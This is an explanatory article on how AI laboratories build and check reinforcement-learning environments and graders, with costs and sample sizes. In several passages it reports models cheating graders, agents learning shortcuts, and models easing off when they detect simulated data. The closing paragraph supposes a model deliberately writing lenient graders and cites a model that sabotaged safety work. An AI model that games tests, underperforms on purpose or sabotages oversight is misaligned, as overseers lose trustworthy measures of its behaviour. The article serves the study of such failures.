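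The cost was modest, at about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per task on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor code. But even after the repairs, Opus 5 could cheat on 72% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts if it had read the grader's code. A model in training doesn't normally see that code, but it makes far more than three attempts.

The system also stops too early on some tasks. It treats a grader as robust when three attacks in a row fail, usually after at least one successful repair. On one KernelBench task it stopped after five repairs, and Opus 5 then found another way to inflate the measured speed. Repairs can also make honest work harder. On SETA, a set of automatically generated command-line tasks, the pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

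People checked little of this directly. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each successful attack was cheating. In a separate audit of 1,860 tasks, models found ways to cheat on 409, and the researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms. This supports the judgement that the original tasks were exploitable, but Zeng and colleagues report no similar human check of the repaired graders.

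### Checking that a repair worked

Blocking a known attack may leave the same weakness open by another route. In their September 2026 work on benchmark repair, Luo and colleagues followed three tasks closely. One patch stopped agents from reading a hidden test through the project's history. The original attack failed when replayed, but another readable copy of the test remained, and one of seven new attempts found it. After the researchers removed that copy, two models made new attempts. None reached the hidden test, and one passed honestly.

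In another task, agents had to reconstruct the description of a robot from its parts. Three models had found the answer in different places online, so blocking a single address wouldn't have helped. The repair cut off all internet access. Afterwards, only one of nine attempts passed, and the judges considered it honest. The task was still solvable, but its earlier pass rate had been a poor measure of its difficulty.

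For the third task, both a human-written patch and an automatic one removed the official solution from the project's history. New attempts passed without cheating under either patch. The results are encouraging, but three tasks are too few to show how often such repairs succeed.

Human checks on the model judges were also limited here. Two of the researchers labelled 39 passing attempts as honest, undeserved or deliberate cheating. They agreed on 31, and the model judges matched their labels on all 31. The eight they disagreed on were probably the hardest, so perfect agreement on the others may make the judges look more reliable than they are. The same judges then decided whether passes on the repaired tasks were honest.

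Neither team trained a policy on the repaired tasks, so it is unknown how much the repairs would reduce reward hacking in training. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no study that measured how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks, the kind of training a simulated shop is for.

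## Which human work remains, and what does it cost?

People still decide what a policy should practise and what counts as success, and they look for faults in environments and graders. A task made by an expert usually costs $200 to $2,000, which can be less than a laboratory spends on computing power to train on it. Language models now write much of the code, but OpenAI's agents still usually fail when researchers have them build a training environment without help.

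### Choosing tasks and defining success

Someone has to decide which skills are worth paying for before anyone builds an environment. Barber and Denain interviewed nine people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories and got written answers from nine more. One founder expected a boom in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports, because laboratories want skills that are both valuable and measurable. A founder said that maths tasks are easy to make, but that what a model learns from them transfers less well to other work. One founder rated knowledge of the field and skill at prompting above machine learning expertise for making good tasks.

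Defining success usually takes much longer than naming a task, which can take one sentence, as it did in NVIDIA's star-counting project. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a division of labour in which software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. In January 2026, people still wrote most rubrics, although a few companies were trying to have models do it. Relying mostly on people seems a reasonable precaution, because models often leave out the criterion that decides a comparison.

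*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a writer who lost her job to ChatGPT and then joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. A few hundred people on the project invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At that rate, four hours of writing would cost $180 before review, management and Mercor's margin.

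Some of the newest environments need much more material. According to a summary by the radio station WOWO, The Atlantic reported in December 2026 on Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer created by the company Turing. Its employees have salaries, performance reviews, disputes and gossip. In another simulation, a family sues an assisted-living facility over a death, and the case file has more than 100 documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. Companies hire former lawyers, investment bankers and consultants to create such scenarios.

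A language model could probably write most of those documents. Making them consistent is harder, because the dates in the medical records must agree with the death certificate and the evidence must support the conclusion that the grader marks as correct. A lawyer also knows which documents a real case would contain and which of them would be misleading.

### Reading attempts

Many faults only become visible when someone reads what the policy did. In a guest post from June 2026, Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, draws on five years of reading attempts, including work on Google's Gemini models. She describes several faults that make a policy learn the wrong lesson:

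- A simulated customer database returns records that are several minutes old. A sales agent acts sensibly on the old data, gets a low score, and learns to send marketing emails instead of following up on deals.
- A grader rewards a support agent for changing a ticket from "open" to "resolved". The agent learns to click "resolve" whether or not it has helped the customer.
- The environment doesn't fully reset between attempts. In the simulated shop, Mei's bottle might already count as returned when the next attempt begins, so the agent would fail because of something it didn't do.
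- A slow tool call returns a default value instead of an error, so the agent never learns to try again.

In all four cases, the code runs and produces a score. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the policy was weak or, with the support agent, excellent.

Auriel W recommends sorting failed attempts into those caused by the policy and those caused by the environment. Her rule of thumb is that if the environment causes more than 5% of failures, developers should fix it before doing anything else. She gives no data for the threshold, and her wording leaves open whether it applies to failures or to all attempts. Even the more lenient limit, 5% of all attempts, is hard to meet on long tasks. If an attempt involves 15 tool calls and any faulty call ruins it, fewer than about one call in 290 can be faulty.

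In *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly*, a post on her own blog, Auriel writes that models often detect when data follows an obvious template, and then put in less effort or look for shortcuts. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a controlled result. If she is right, a simulated shop in which every customer has a similar name and order history could pass all the usual checks and still train a policy badly.

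The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking. One founder said it took many rounds of revision to make a grader robust. A researcher at a laboratory complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors have a language model write the site without checking it properly. The researcher thought this was why there were so many useless environments. In these cases, generating environments with a model hasn't removed the need to check them, and the buyer ends up doing it.

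Managing the people who check is also difficult. One founder said that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up, and that finding experts was easier than supervising them. A researcher asked how a company could make sure that its contractors weren't simply using language models. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing this. An expert's opinion is worth little as a check on a model if the expert gets it from a similar model.

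### Prices

| What a laboratory buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

Most of these figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews, so they are rough and date from January 2026. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. One website can hold hundreds of tasks, which lowers the cost per task. A $20,000 site used for 200 tasks adds $100 to each. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such sites and reuses them for later models.

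Models can generate tasks for far less, between six cents and $5 each in the pipelines of Song and colleagues and Noronha and colleagues. But neither price includes human checking, so the difference from $200 overstates what a laboratory would save.

Building environments also takes less new human work when people have already done much of it for another reason. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of tasks drawn from 450,000 code changes that developers had submitted to public projects. A language model wrote installation instructions, and a program ran each project's tests before and after the change. Only 21,336 tasks, just under 5%, passed all the filters, but nobody had to write a new bug report, fix or test. This works much less well for refunds or legal cases, since companies rarely publish their customer records along with the correct decisions.

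Total spending is large but well below spending on computing power. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain compare this budget with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computing in 2026. Investors evidently expect demand to continue. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the start-up Plato had raised $16 million to build simulated jobs for AI agents.

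### An illustration: what unchecked tasks could cost

Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing power per task during reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory trains on 1,000 tasks set in generated websites, and 51.4% of them are infeasible, as on the unrepaired sites described earlier. It would spend

$$514 \times \$2{,}400 = \$1{,}233{,}600$$

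on tasks that no attempt can complete. If the grader correctly rejects every attempt, GRPO learns nothing from them.

Suppose a person tries to solve each task before training and spends half an hour on each one. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an hour of a decent software engineer's time costs about $100. At that rate, the review would cost $50,000 and save up to $1.23 million. It would pay for itself even if each task took the reviewer 12 hours.

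The result depends heavily on the computing cost, which Greenblatt put much lower, at roughly $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. It also depends on how many tasks are infeasible. The table gives the break-even review time per task, at which checking costs as much as it saves. The last two columns use an infeasibility rate of 5.2%, the share of tasks that remained infeasible after models repaired the sites.

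| Computing cost per task | Waste, 51.4% infeasible | Break-even | Waste, 5.2% infeasible | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5,140 | 3 minutes | $520 | 19 seconds |
| $1,000 | $514,000 | 5 hours | $52,000 | 31 minutes |
| $2,400 | $1,233,600 | 12 hours | $124,800 | 75 minutes |

A half-hour check is worth the money at $2,400 per task, even after automatic repair, but never at $10. A lawyer might need far more than 75 minutes to work through a case with 100 documents, and would probably charge more than $100 an hour.

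These figures assume that the reviewer finds every infeasible task, that replacing one costs nothing, and that the laboratory would otherwise spend the full computing budget on it. The last assumption is the weakest, because a laboratory could drop any task that the policy fails 64 times in a row. Greenblatt guesses that a long attempt costs between $0.10 and $1, so 64 attempts at each of the 514 infeasible tasks would cost only about $3,300 to $33,000.

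But this rule would also discard 27% of the solvable tasks with a 2% pass rate, and those may be among the most useful for later training. It is probably cheapest to let the policy try every task first and have people attempt only the ones it never passes.

A task with a lenient grader can also have a reasonable pass rate and still teach the policy to skip the customer's confirmation. Neither the 64 attempts nor a person solving the task honestly would reveal that, so someone has to compare the grader's verdicts with an expert's.

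### How many expert verdicts are needed?

Suppose a laboratory wants to know what share of refunds its policy handles correctly. It could have experts judge a random sample. To save money, it could instead have a model judge assess thousands of attempts and have the experts assess a few of them. The laboratory would use the experts' assessments to estimate how often the judge is too lenient or too strict, then correct the judge's overall figure.

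Dorner and colleagues proved in 2024, according to Zhang's summary, that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, no matter how its bias is corrected. A true label is a verdict known to be right, in practice usually an expert's.

If the policy gets 900 of 1,000 attempts right, an equally accurate judge misjudges 100 of them. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong attempts, and its 100 mistakes are false alarms. Even then, only half of the 200 flagged attempts are wrong, so the laboratory can't determine from a flag alone whether an attempt is wrong.

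Dividing the judge's mistakes differently between misses and false alarms doesn't help. If it misses 50 of the wrong attempts, it flags the other 50 and also flags 50 correct ones, so half of its flags are still right.

More formally, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, and the experts see a random sample, the number of true labels needed for a given precision shrinks by the factor $1-\rho^2$. For a policy that is right a share $p$ of the time, with $p$ above one half, the highest value an equally accurate judge can reach is

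$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

This leaves a factor of $1/(2p)$, which is at least one half. The table shows the number of labels needed to measure the 90% success rate to within about two percentage points.

| Judge | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| Wrong on 10% of attempts, half of them false alarms | 722 |
| Wrong on 10%, all false alarms | 500 |
| Wrong on 5%, all false alarms | 333 |
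| Wrong on 1%, all false alarms | 91 |

The limit disappears once the judge is more accurate than the policy. Running code, looking up a fact or comparing the shop's database with the expected outcome can give a judge information that the policy lacked. A judge can also be more accurate because the policy is bad at the task. If the policy solves only 10% of tasks, almost any judge will be right more often than that. The limit therefore matters most for strong models on tasks they usually get right, when no stronger model is available to judge them.

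A laboratory can also need fewer labels if it chooses which attempts the experts check. If it knew that the judge flagged every wrong attempt, the experts could check only the flagged ones, and 100 labels would be enough instead of 500. But it can't know that without checking some unflagged attempts. If the judge misses half of the wrong attempts, even the best choice of attempts reduces the number of labels only from 722 to 656.

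The theorem limits how far a laboratory can replace experts when it measures whether training worked. It doesn't mean that experts must supply half of the rewards used in training, because a reward only has to favour better attempts over worse ones. A policy can therefore learn from a judge whose average score is far too high.

If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour per label, 900 labels cost $45,000 and 500 cost $25,000. Both amounts are small compared with the $2.4 million of computing power in the illustration. But the laboratory has to pay for new labels for each kind of task, and probably again as training changes the mistakes the policy makes.

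### Will models take over the rest?

In September 2025, Greenblatt doubted the argument that models would soon cross a threshold, start building high-quality environments for themselves and so improve much faster. He expected a gradual increase rather than a sudden jump, because he argued that models would spend some time helping people build mediocre environments before they could build good ones mostly alone. He had seen little evidence that such help had sped up progress over the previous year, though he thought it was hard to tell.

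He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment, so a model would have to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. His rough forecast was that this would happen in perhaps three years, around 2028. By "mostly autonomously", he meant that people make suggestions and models carry them out, so someone would still choose what to build.

OpenAI's plans are at least as ambitious. Its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but notes that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A second report with the same main title (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help.

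| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates on both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months, which makes Greenblatt's estimate of three years look plausible and perhaps slightly pessimistic. But a 35% success rate on tasks of up to eight hours is still far from 80% on 24-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself says some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

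The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report, states that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and evaluation.

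Failures in this kind of work are also easy to miss. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that people have to correct. For example, an environment with a lenient grader can look finished because it runs and produces rewards.

The agents are already very useful as assistants. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that models would help people build environments long before they could build them mostly alone.

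Companies that sell human expertise naturally expect it to remain necessary. Mercor (2025) argues that people will have to create evaluations and train agents for as long as there are tasks in the economy that people can do and agents can't. This is probably true, but it leaves open how many people will be needed. If models learn to handle ordinary refunds, experts may move on to harder cases, of which there could be far fewer. One OpenAI researcher told Mercor that they had no confidence people would stay ahead of models at generating ideas for long.

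People may still need to be involved after models become capable enough to do this work, because the models might not be trustworthy. Environments and graders shape what the next model learns, and a model with goals that conflicted with some kind of training could deliberately write a grader that was slightly too lenient. This would look just like the unintentional errors that models already make. A second model might catch it, unless its goals conflicted with the training in the same way. This is only a possibility, but the Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety work is a reason to take it seriously.
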